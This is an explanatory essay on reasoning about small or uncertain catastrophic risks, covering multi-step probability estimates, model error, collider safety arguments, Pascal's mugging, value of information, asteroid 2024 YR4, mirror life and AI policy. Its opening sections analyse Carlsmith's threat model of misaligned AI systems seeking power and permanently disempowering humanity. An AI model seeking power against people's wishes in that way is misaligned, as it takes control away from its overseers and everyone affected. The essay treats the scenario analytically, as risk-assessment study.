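A guess is easier to examine if the person making it splits it into steps. If a disaster requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

So every step can be likely and the conclusion still probably false. If each step has a 50% chance, the result is 0.016.

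The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe. In the table below, each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
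| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power in ways that cause great harm | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

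Carlsmith's total is about 5%, though he later raised it to roughly 10%. The total is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities behind it. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points takes it to about 12%, and lowering them by the same amount takes it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

The result covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and cases in which a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Suppose there is a 3% chance of another kind of catastrophe if his chain of events doesn't happen. The total is then 5% plus 3% of the other 95%, or about 8%. Other routes raise the total proportionally more when the main one is less likely. With six steps at 50% each, the same addition would nearly triple the total, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

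It is also a mistake to treat linked premises as independent. Imagine six premises that each have a 50% chance, but all depend on whether AI is hard to control. If it is, which is as likely as not, each premise has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance that all six are true is

(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.27,

which is 17 times the 0.016 that comes from multiplying six 50% chances. Once the first premise turns out to be true, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82%.

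Links between premises can also lower the overall probability. If AI systems did serious damage, governments might ban similar ones, so the truth of Carlsmith's fourth premise could make the fifth less likely. He handles these links correctly by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. But it is hard to imagine a world in which four surprising things have already happened, and an estimator can easily judge the fifth by today's world instead.

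Splitting the same scenario into more steps can also lower the estimate, unless each smaller step gets a higher probability than the larger one it came from. Twelve steps at 80% each give about 7%. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, but he did not think this proved much because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people, mostly from online forums that discuss AI risk, about a modified version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying their average answers for the steps gives an overall risk of 18.7%. When asked for the overall risk directly, the same people gave an average of 23.2%, so splitting the question into steps lowered the estimate only a little.

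But the essay's own best estimate is only 1.6%, because it accounts for the uncertainty in each step. Suppose, for example, that there are three steps, and the true chance of each is either 90% or 10%, with both equally likely. In one case out of eight, all three chances are high and the overall risk is 73%. In the other seven it is about 8% or less, so the risk is probably well below the average of 12.5%.

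The seven cases are the better guide to what sort of world we probably live in, but decisions about how much to spend on safety should use the average, since most of the expected harm comes from the eighth case. The essay suggests spending more on finding out which sort of world this is, for instance by studying whether alignment will be easy. This research makes sense whichever figure is used.

### When the calculation may be wrong

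Experts sometimes calculate that a disaster has a chance of one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this is the chance of disaster if the calculation is right. To get the actual chance, we also have to allow for model error.

Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

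Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. The second half of the formula is then 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The first half adds only about one in a billion, so the total is still about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

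| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster | Compared with the stated one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | Twice |

The figure in the first column is usually the hardest to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and finding a flaw may leave the danger as unlikely as it was before.

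The chance of a flaw is a little easier to estimate. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 medical papers, but one analysis suggests they would retract between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill patients, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Medicine is only a rough guide to physics, but these figures make 1 in 1,000 look like a reasonable estimate of the chance of a flaw.

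Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in three places:

- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
- **The model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear physics but left out an important reaction.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

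Allowing for model error hardly changes a moderate estimate, such as 10%. It raises very low estimates and, for the same reason, lowers very high ones. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 81%.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but holding on to it seems just as likely to have that effect, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept a stated risk of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million would raise the overall risk estimate to about one in 10 million.

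### Two particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered fears that a collision might make a black hole, tip empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light, or make a "strangelet". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

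Nature has already done much of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. In the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei have been at least as violent as those planned for RHIC, and none has tipped space into another state. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. If they are no more dangerous than the natural ones, the chance that any of them would do it is at most about

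2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

For nuclei as heavy as gold, which are rarer in cosmic rays, the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it makes keeps moving at high speed and may break up before it stops. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues accept that under certain assumptions, which they find implausible, the Moon's survival does not show that RHIC is safe.

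Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, where they could leave slow strangelets that would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often strangelets can form. But the argument fails if a strangelet falls apart before it reaches a star but lasts long enough to do harm in a laboratory.

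Jaffe and colleagues reply that inventing a way round the evidence doesn't make the danger more likely. They rest their case mainly on theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, their charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make one. They think each of these is unlikely. This is the same method Carlsmith uses, applied here to reassure, and it calls for the same caution. All four judgements depend on how well physicists can apply the theory of the force between quarks, so an error in one judgement could affect the others.

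Dar and his co-authors published an upper limit on the risk from strangelets of about 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is only one in a million, that adds 3 in a billion to the risk, which is more than the published limit.

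A low upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe can still allow many expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent notes that if the chance of killing six billion people is at most 2 in 100 million, the expected number of deaths is at most 120. He calculates that to match the standards for radiation safety, the risk of such a catastrophe should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

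Five years after the RHIC collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, criticised arguments that infer safety from the Earth's survival, because observers always find that their own planet has survived. They based their own estimate on when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most civilisations would have arisen early, before disaster struck, but the Earth formed quite late. From this they calculated that the chance of a collider disaster was less than 10⁻¹² a year.

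Ord and colleagues treat this as a flaw that physicists found and fixed, though they warn that the new argument could be flawed too. Kent argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that it is flawed. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet that formed early has the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers as one that formed late, so we can't infer the rate from the date when the Earth formed. He seems to be right about anything that can destroy a planet only once it exists, such as a strangelet that lands on it. The repaired safety argument, for a machine that was already running, therefore probably contained a serious mistake too.

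The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, has more layers. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone. For black holes, they also had to deal with the difference between fast and slow particles:

1. By Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes at all. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions.
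2. If it did make them, they should decay almost at once. (Physicists broadly agree on this, but nobody has observed it.)
3. If they didn't decay, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here.
4. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, either they would take billions of years to harm the Earth, or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

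The links between these steps make the case stronger. A black hole could lose its charge only through a process that relies on much the same physics as the decay in step 2. If physicists are wrong about the decay, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, so a black hole is unlikely to be both stable and neutral. Step 4 relies on observations of stars and doesn't depend on that physics being right.

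Part of the earlier reassurance failed. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, had explained why present-day colliders could not make black holes, and that later work in string theory undermined his assumptions. This did not make a disaster likely, because a black hole would still have had to survive and grow to cause one.

Several layers of argument are worth more than one very small number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, though physicists had not published any figure. Even if the argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, the risk if it were flawed would have to be below 10⁻³⁴ for the total to be that low, and nobody knows enough to say that it is.

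Ord and colleagues wanted more work done before the LHC went ahead. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was. A physicist could probably defend a much lower figure, since most mistakes in the safety case would not make a black hole that destroys the Earth any more likely. But someone has to make that argument separately, because a calculation that assumes the safety case is sound leaves out the chance of disaster if it is flawed.

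They suggest asking separate teams to repeat the calculation, looking for arguments that don't share assumptions, and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. Kent adds that people should agree on an acceptable risk well before the machine is ready, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in the experiment.

### How to report a number

A probability is most useful when it comes with a range, the reasons for the estimate, and what would change it. It should also come with an exact definition of the event and a date by which the event would have to happen.

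The range should show how unsure the forecaster is, not how much forecasters disagree with one another, because a group that agrees closely may share the same mistake. A figure such as 0.38% may be the correct median of a survey, but it is far too precise for one person's estimate of a speculative risk.

Anyone who gives a probability should say which of the three sources it comes from, what it leaves out, and what it assumes people will do. Suppose an asteroid has a 2% chance of being on course for the Earth, and engineers with a rocket would have a 90% chance of deflecting it. The risk of impact is 2% if nobody acts and 0.2% if the engineers do, and someone who hears only the second figure may decide that there is no need to build the rocket. For AI, it is harder to define "nobody acts", because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

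Here is an invented report, loosely based on Carlsmith's figures.

> I put the chance that misaligned AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070 at about 5%, though I could defend anything from 1% to 40%. The estimate rests on my own judgement of six premises, not on a frequency or a tested model. It leaves out people who misuse AI, and it assumes that governments respond to accidents about as well as they have in other industries. Over the next three years, researchers will test whether fixes for misbehaviour still work in conditions unlike those in training. I will lower my estimate to 2% if the fixes mostly work and raise it to 10% if they mostly don't.

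A reader who knows nothing about AI can still check whether these figures are consistent. As with the inspection of the ship's boilers, today's 5% has to equal the average of the two later figures, weighted by the chance of each result. It does only if the writer gives the bad result a 3 in 8 chance, since 3/8 × 10% + 5/8 × 2% = 5%. If the writer thinks the fixes will probably fail, today's estimate should be higher than 5%.

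## Deciding what to do when the probability is small or unknown

Expected value is a sensible way to decide whether to spend £1 million on a precaution against a £200 million loss. But when the possible harm is enormous and the probability is tiny, using it can lead people to do absurd things.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a compact way to write huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

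Hardly anyone would believe him. But expected value justifies keeping the five dollars only if the probability that he is telling the truth is small enough to offset the number of deaths. Yudkowsky pointed out that an extra arrow makes the number vastly larger but the story only slightly more complicated. If people judge a story's probability by its simplicity, the probability falls much more slowly than the number of deaths rises. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he worried that an AI that strictly followed the calculation might, and he had no satisfactory solution.

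In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with ten times the money in it. Pascal thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal finds that much less likely because he doubts the man has so much money. Many real swindles fail because a bigger promise is harder to believe.

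The mugger then claims he can use magic to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. Pascal's expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days,

so he hands over the wallet.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might just as easily kill all those people because someone did pay. That sort of reply works against Roko's basilisk, but it is weaker here. One reader answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to favor paying.

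### Ignoring tiny probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This lets us refuse the mugger, but someone has to choose the cut-off, and the result can depend on how the risk is described. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is only about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would take this risk seriously if it is stated per century but ignore it if it is stated per minute.

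Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and a very large number. Only one result loses money, so the game is clearly worth playing. But if there are enough possible results, each one is very unlikely, so someone who ignores very unlikely results will ignore all of them and have no reason to play.

People could instead ignore only the very best and very worst results, up to a fixed total probability, which solves the problem with the game. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either brings back the absurd advice or leads to circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

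A better reason to ignore some tiny probabilities is that nobody knows what they are. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence often can't fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome. This defence doesn't cover tiny probabilities that people can calculate, such as a one in 100 million chance of winning a lottery, which anyone can work out by counting the tickets. Pascal has nothing to count, and could as easily have said one in 10 quintillion, which would have made the offer a bad one.

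### Shrinking the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different answer in a 2011 post on its blog, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He recommends starting with how much good similar actions typically do, and adjusting that estimate only as far as the quality of the evidence justifies.

Suppose charities typically do *m* units of good per pound, and *s* measures how much they vary. Someone estimates that a new charity does *x* units, with a likely error of *e*. If both the variation and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

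(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

If *m* and *s* are both 1, a claim that the charity does 100 units of good per pound comes out like this:

| Likely error in the claim | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

If the mugger promises 1,000 units instead, and the likely error rises to 1,000 as well, the adjusted estimate is 1.001. He gains nothing by promising more unless he also provides better evidence.

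The drawback of this method is that the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Assuming that benefits follow a bell curve means treating enormous benefits as almost impossible from the outset. If a few actions do thousands of times more good than typical ones, as the eradication of smallpox probably did, the method will then reject some true claims. People also have to decide which actions count as similar, and for a harm without precedent that is the same problem as choosing a reference class.

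### Accepting the result

A few philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize can justify a gamble, however unlikely it is to pay off. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates this with a choice about how to spend $2,000. The money could buy bed nets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or it could pay for research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the bed nets.

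But he doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are worth much. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

He also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let facts that seem irrelevant affect their choices. Suppose someone refuses the mugger on the grounds that there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, and that each extra happy life adds less as the world gets closer to it. Then the value of saving a life today depends on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, or on how things are going on a planet 500 light years away.

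Fanaticism also has strange consequences. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics would have to spend their lives chasing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible.

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives another example, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two happy lives if that takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, so a fanatic values a chance to play more than any prize the game can give. A fanatic who has just won 1,024 happy lives would give them up to play again, and would do the same after any other result.

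### Why every answer has a price

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that these problems are hard to avoid. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

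Each swap looked like a good deal, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such choices must do one of three things:

- It is timid, and at some point rejects a swap that offers any increase in the prize, however large, for a tiny loss of probability.
- It is reckless, and approves of giving up a sure thing for an almost hopeless gamble.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

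In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, fanaticism is reckless, and a theory that puts an upper limit on value is timid. They find such a limit especially implausible for suffering, because another year of misery does not seem less bad after many others.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when it gives bad results. That is sensible advice for anyone who meets Pascal's mugger. But people must judge for themselves when the theory has failed, and someone who dislikes a conclusion may decide too soon that it has.

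### Why a 1% or 10% risk is a different problem

People often dismiss warnings about AI or pandemics as Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the phrase has come to mean any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. In the thought experiment, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so a 1% risk is 100 trillion times as likely.

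A precaution against a 1% risk can be worthwhile even when the stakes aren't astronomical. People insure their homes against fire, although far fewer than one home in 100 burns down each year. No sensible cut-off for ignoring tiny probabilities would exclude a 1% risk, and a timid person and a reckless one can agree to guard against it.

The number still needs support. The mugger could say there is a 10% chance he is telling the truth, but saying so would not make the figure correct. If 10% is only a guess, the right response is to ask what it is based on, and perhaps to shrink it as Karnofsky suggests.

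People also need to separate the chance of the harm from the chance that a particular action will prevent it. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a tiny but real chance of affecting humanity's whole future. Even if the risk of extinction were 10%, this would still be a mugging, because the pint is so unlikely to prevent it.

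Small contributions can add up, though. If a million people each reduce a risk by one in 100 million, together they reduce it by one percentage point. A government deciding whether to pay for all their work should consider the whole percentage point, not each person's share.

### When to find out first

Even a well-supported risk of a few per cent does not always justify the full precaution. If the doubt comes from missing knowledge, it may take fewer resources to study the question first.

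Suppose a harm would cost £1,000 million. There is a 20% chance that the risk is real. If it is real, the harm has a 10% chance of happening, and otherwise it can't happen. A precaution that costs £30 million would prevent the harm completely, and a study that costs £2 million would show whether the risk is real.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 | 20 |
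| Take the precaution now | 30 | 30 |
| Study, then take the precaution only if the risk is real | 2 + 0.2 × 30 | 8 |

The study is the best option because people can then skip the precaution in the four cases out of five where they don't need it. Without the study, doing nothing is better than taking the precaution. But if the study finds that the risk is real, the expected loss rises to 100, and the precaution is well worth its cost of 30.

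Suppose the 2% overall chance of harm in this example comes purely from chance, like the roll of a fifty-sided die. People would learn nothing useful from a study, and if they paid for one and then did nothing, their expected cost would be 22 instead of 20. So "more research is needed" is good advice only when the research could change what people do.

The study might also finish too late. If that happens with probability *q*, and people do nothing in the meantime, the expected cost is

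2 + (1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × 20 = 8 + 14*q*.

Studying is better than doing nothing as long as this is below 20, which is true until *q* reaches about 0.86. Even a study that will probably finish too late can be worth paying for if it is this cheap.

It also makes sense to take temporary measures that allow more time for study. If there is a 50% chance that the study will be too late, the expected cost is 15. If a temporary measure costing 1 reduces that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to 10.4.

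But people sometimes have to act before they know whether a risk is real. If the chance that it is real were 40%, doing nothing would have an expected cost of 40, and studying first would have an expected cost of 14 + 28*q, where q is the chance that the study comes too late. Taking the precaution immediately, for 30, would then be the best choice if q were more than about 57%.

These sums assume the study is always right. If it missed a real risk one time in four, the expected cost in the original example would rise from 8 to 11.5. That is still better than doing nothing, but it might not be if the study missed real risks more often.

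### From checking to restricting

People can usually do something between ignoring a risk and doing everything possible about it. The villagers who live below a hill that may be unstable have several such options.

| Response | What the villagers might do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Ask a geologist whether the hill could slide | Someone has described a way the harm could happen |
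| Monitor | Measure the cracks after every storm | The danger would give some warning |
| Take cheap, reversible steps | Clear the drains and plan an escape route | The steps help even if the estimate is badly wrong |
| Set triggers | Agree to leave if a crack widens by 5 cm | There would still be time to act after the trigger |
| Restrict | Forbid anyone to live below the hill | The evidence is strong, or waiting could make action impossible |

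The more expensive, disruptive or hard to reverse a response is, the more evidence it should require. A town shouldn't need proof of a coming landslide before it pays a geologist to inspect a hill, but it would be unfair to demolish people's homes because one passer-by thought the hill looked unstable.

A good trigger for action specifies a measurable condition, what people will do when it is met, and who is responsible for doing it. People should choose the trigger before they know the result, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the result isn't serious enough to act on.

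### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers had agreed on triggers for action before anyone discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. An international network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Space agencies begin to plan possible missions if the object is over 50 metres wide and might hit within 50 years. Planning on the ground, such as for evacuations, begins when there is a 10% chance of an impact within 20 years.

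A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. By late January its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning. The space agencies' planning group chose to wait for more observations before recommending a mission.

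Astronomers couldn't wait indefinitely, because the asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint for most telescopes. It would not come back into view until 2028, and if they had still been unsure by then, engineers would have had only four years to prepare and carry out a mission. So observatories gave the asteroid priority, and astronomers arranged to use the James Webb Space Telescope, which could follow it for longer.

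On 18 February NASA put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth at 3.1%. Six days later it was 0.004%. False alarms about asteroids often follow this pattern of a rise and then a collapse, which doesn't mean that astronomers made a mistake. If there are 1,000 equally likely orbits and 20 of them hit the Earth, the chance of an impact is 2%. If new measurements exclude 355 orbits that miss, 20 of the remaining 645 still hit, and the chance rises to 3.1%. It falls to almost nothing when further measurements exclude those 20.

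Later measurements left about a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead, and astronomers ruled this out too after the Webb telescope observed it again in February 2026.

The warning was a false alarm, but checking it took little besides telescope time. Nobody evacuated a city or launched a rocket. If the asteroid had been on course to hit the Earth, the same observations would have given people almost eight years to respond.

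### Mirror life

The warning about mirror life was harder to handle, because the most direct way to test it would be to create the danger.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Scientists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

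In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, and explained why in a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It couldn't digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, but it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants, and it would be hard to stop.

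"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would be very hard to make. It recommended that nobody try to make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such attempts. It did not propose stopping research on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

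One reason to take the warning seriously is that Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who gave it, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. People who argue against their own research have less reason to exaggerate its dangers than people who compete with it. The scientists could still be wrong, but they also published their argument in enough detail for other biologists to look for mistakes.

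The case for restricting mirror bacteria is unusually good, even though nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Forbidding them would sacrifice little, since nobody can make one yet and most of the expected benefits come from individual mirror-image molecules. If someone released one, there might be no way to undo it. Researchers can also keep studying the risk without making a whole organism, for example by testing how immune cells react to mirror-image proteins.

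During 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what to do, and UNESCO's bioethics committee made a non-binding recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Much of the debate had moved on to where restrictions should begin. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are still very far off and that fear of them should not hold back useful work on mirror-image molecules.

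Zhu's objection is about what would be lost under a restriction, so it is stronger against a ban on ribosomes than against a ban on bacteria. Funders might help to settle the objection by allowing work on individual molecules but requiring an independent review before anyone tries to combine them into a system that could make more of its own parts.

### How much evidence should a government need?

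Restrictions on AI are much harder to agree on, because they would affect many more people and the technology already has large benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor demand that governments justify such restrictions. They base this demand on the principle, set out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

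They think a public justification matters most when a policy imposes large burdens and some people bear more of them than others. If a government forbids companies to release AI models that anyone can download, the people who would have used those models lose something definite. The government owes them a better explanation than that a forecaster put the risk at 10%. For the asteroid, by contrast, officials could have pointed to measurements that any astronomer could check.

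"AI as Normal Technology," a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means preparing so that harms do less damage and people recover sooner. Better cybersecurity, for instance, helps defend against any attacker, so people can see that it is useful without agreeing on a probability.

This is a strong argument for taking measures that build resilience first. But resilience works best against harms that people can recover from, and extinction is not one of them. Resilience may still help prevent a catastrophe by stopping a small failure from becoming a large one, but people who expect a sudden, overwhelming attack will reasonably doubt that it is enough. A government that does nothing also exposes people to a risk that some of them reasonably reject. It should have to justify inaction to the public as well as coercion,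 although the standard is usually stricter for coercion.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that policy should rest on evidence. But they warn that governments that wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating may never get it, because AI companies control much of the information and have little reason to look for bad news about their own products. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades calling for more research while casting doubt on the research that existed.

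They therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals for such rules include requiring companies to document their systems, report serious incidents and give outside researchers enough access to check for problems. These rules take up some of companies' time and reduce their secrecy, but they don't stop anyone from building or using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures, so the two sides disagree less than it might seem. The need to justify policies to the public is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before a ban, but not before an incident-reporting rule, since the rule is how people would get the evidence. A government can justify such a rule to sceptics by saying that it will help show whether they are right.

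### Promises to act later

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm. In the example above, acting early might waste 30, while the risk of waiting depends on *q*.

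When the probability of a danger is small or unknown, it seems to help to agree in advance on triggers, meaning evidence that would lead to specific actions. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely gives up little by promising to act if it appears. Some companies and governments have tried this for AI.

Anthropic was among the first AI companies to set triggers for added precautions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards fell behind those abilities. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. This was a sensible way to use a trigger, because a company that waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards treats gaps in its testing as evidence of safety.

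The promise to pause lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version relies on published safety plans and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company stops while its rivals carry on, the danger may arrive almost as soon, and the most careful company may have less influence over what happens. But the leading companies are usually close together, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead may not apply when it matters. Anyone who worried less about AI because of the original pledge now has reason to worry somewhat more.

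The asteroid triggers were easier to keep than Anthropic's because several independent groups calculated the odds and no astronomer lost business by issuing a warning. Anthropic wrote its own rule, did much of the testing and would have paid most of the cost of a pause. Such a promise is more likely to hold if outsiders check the measurements and the same rule binds every competitor.

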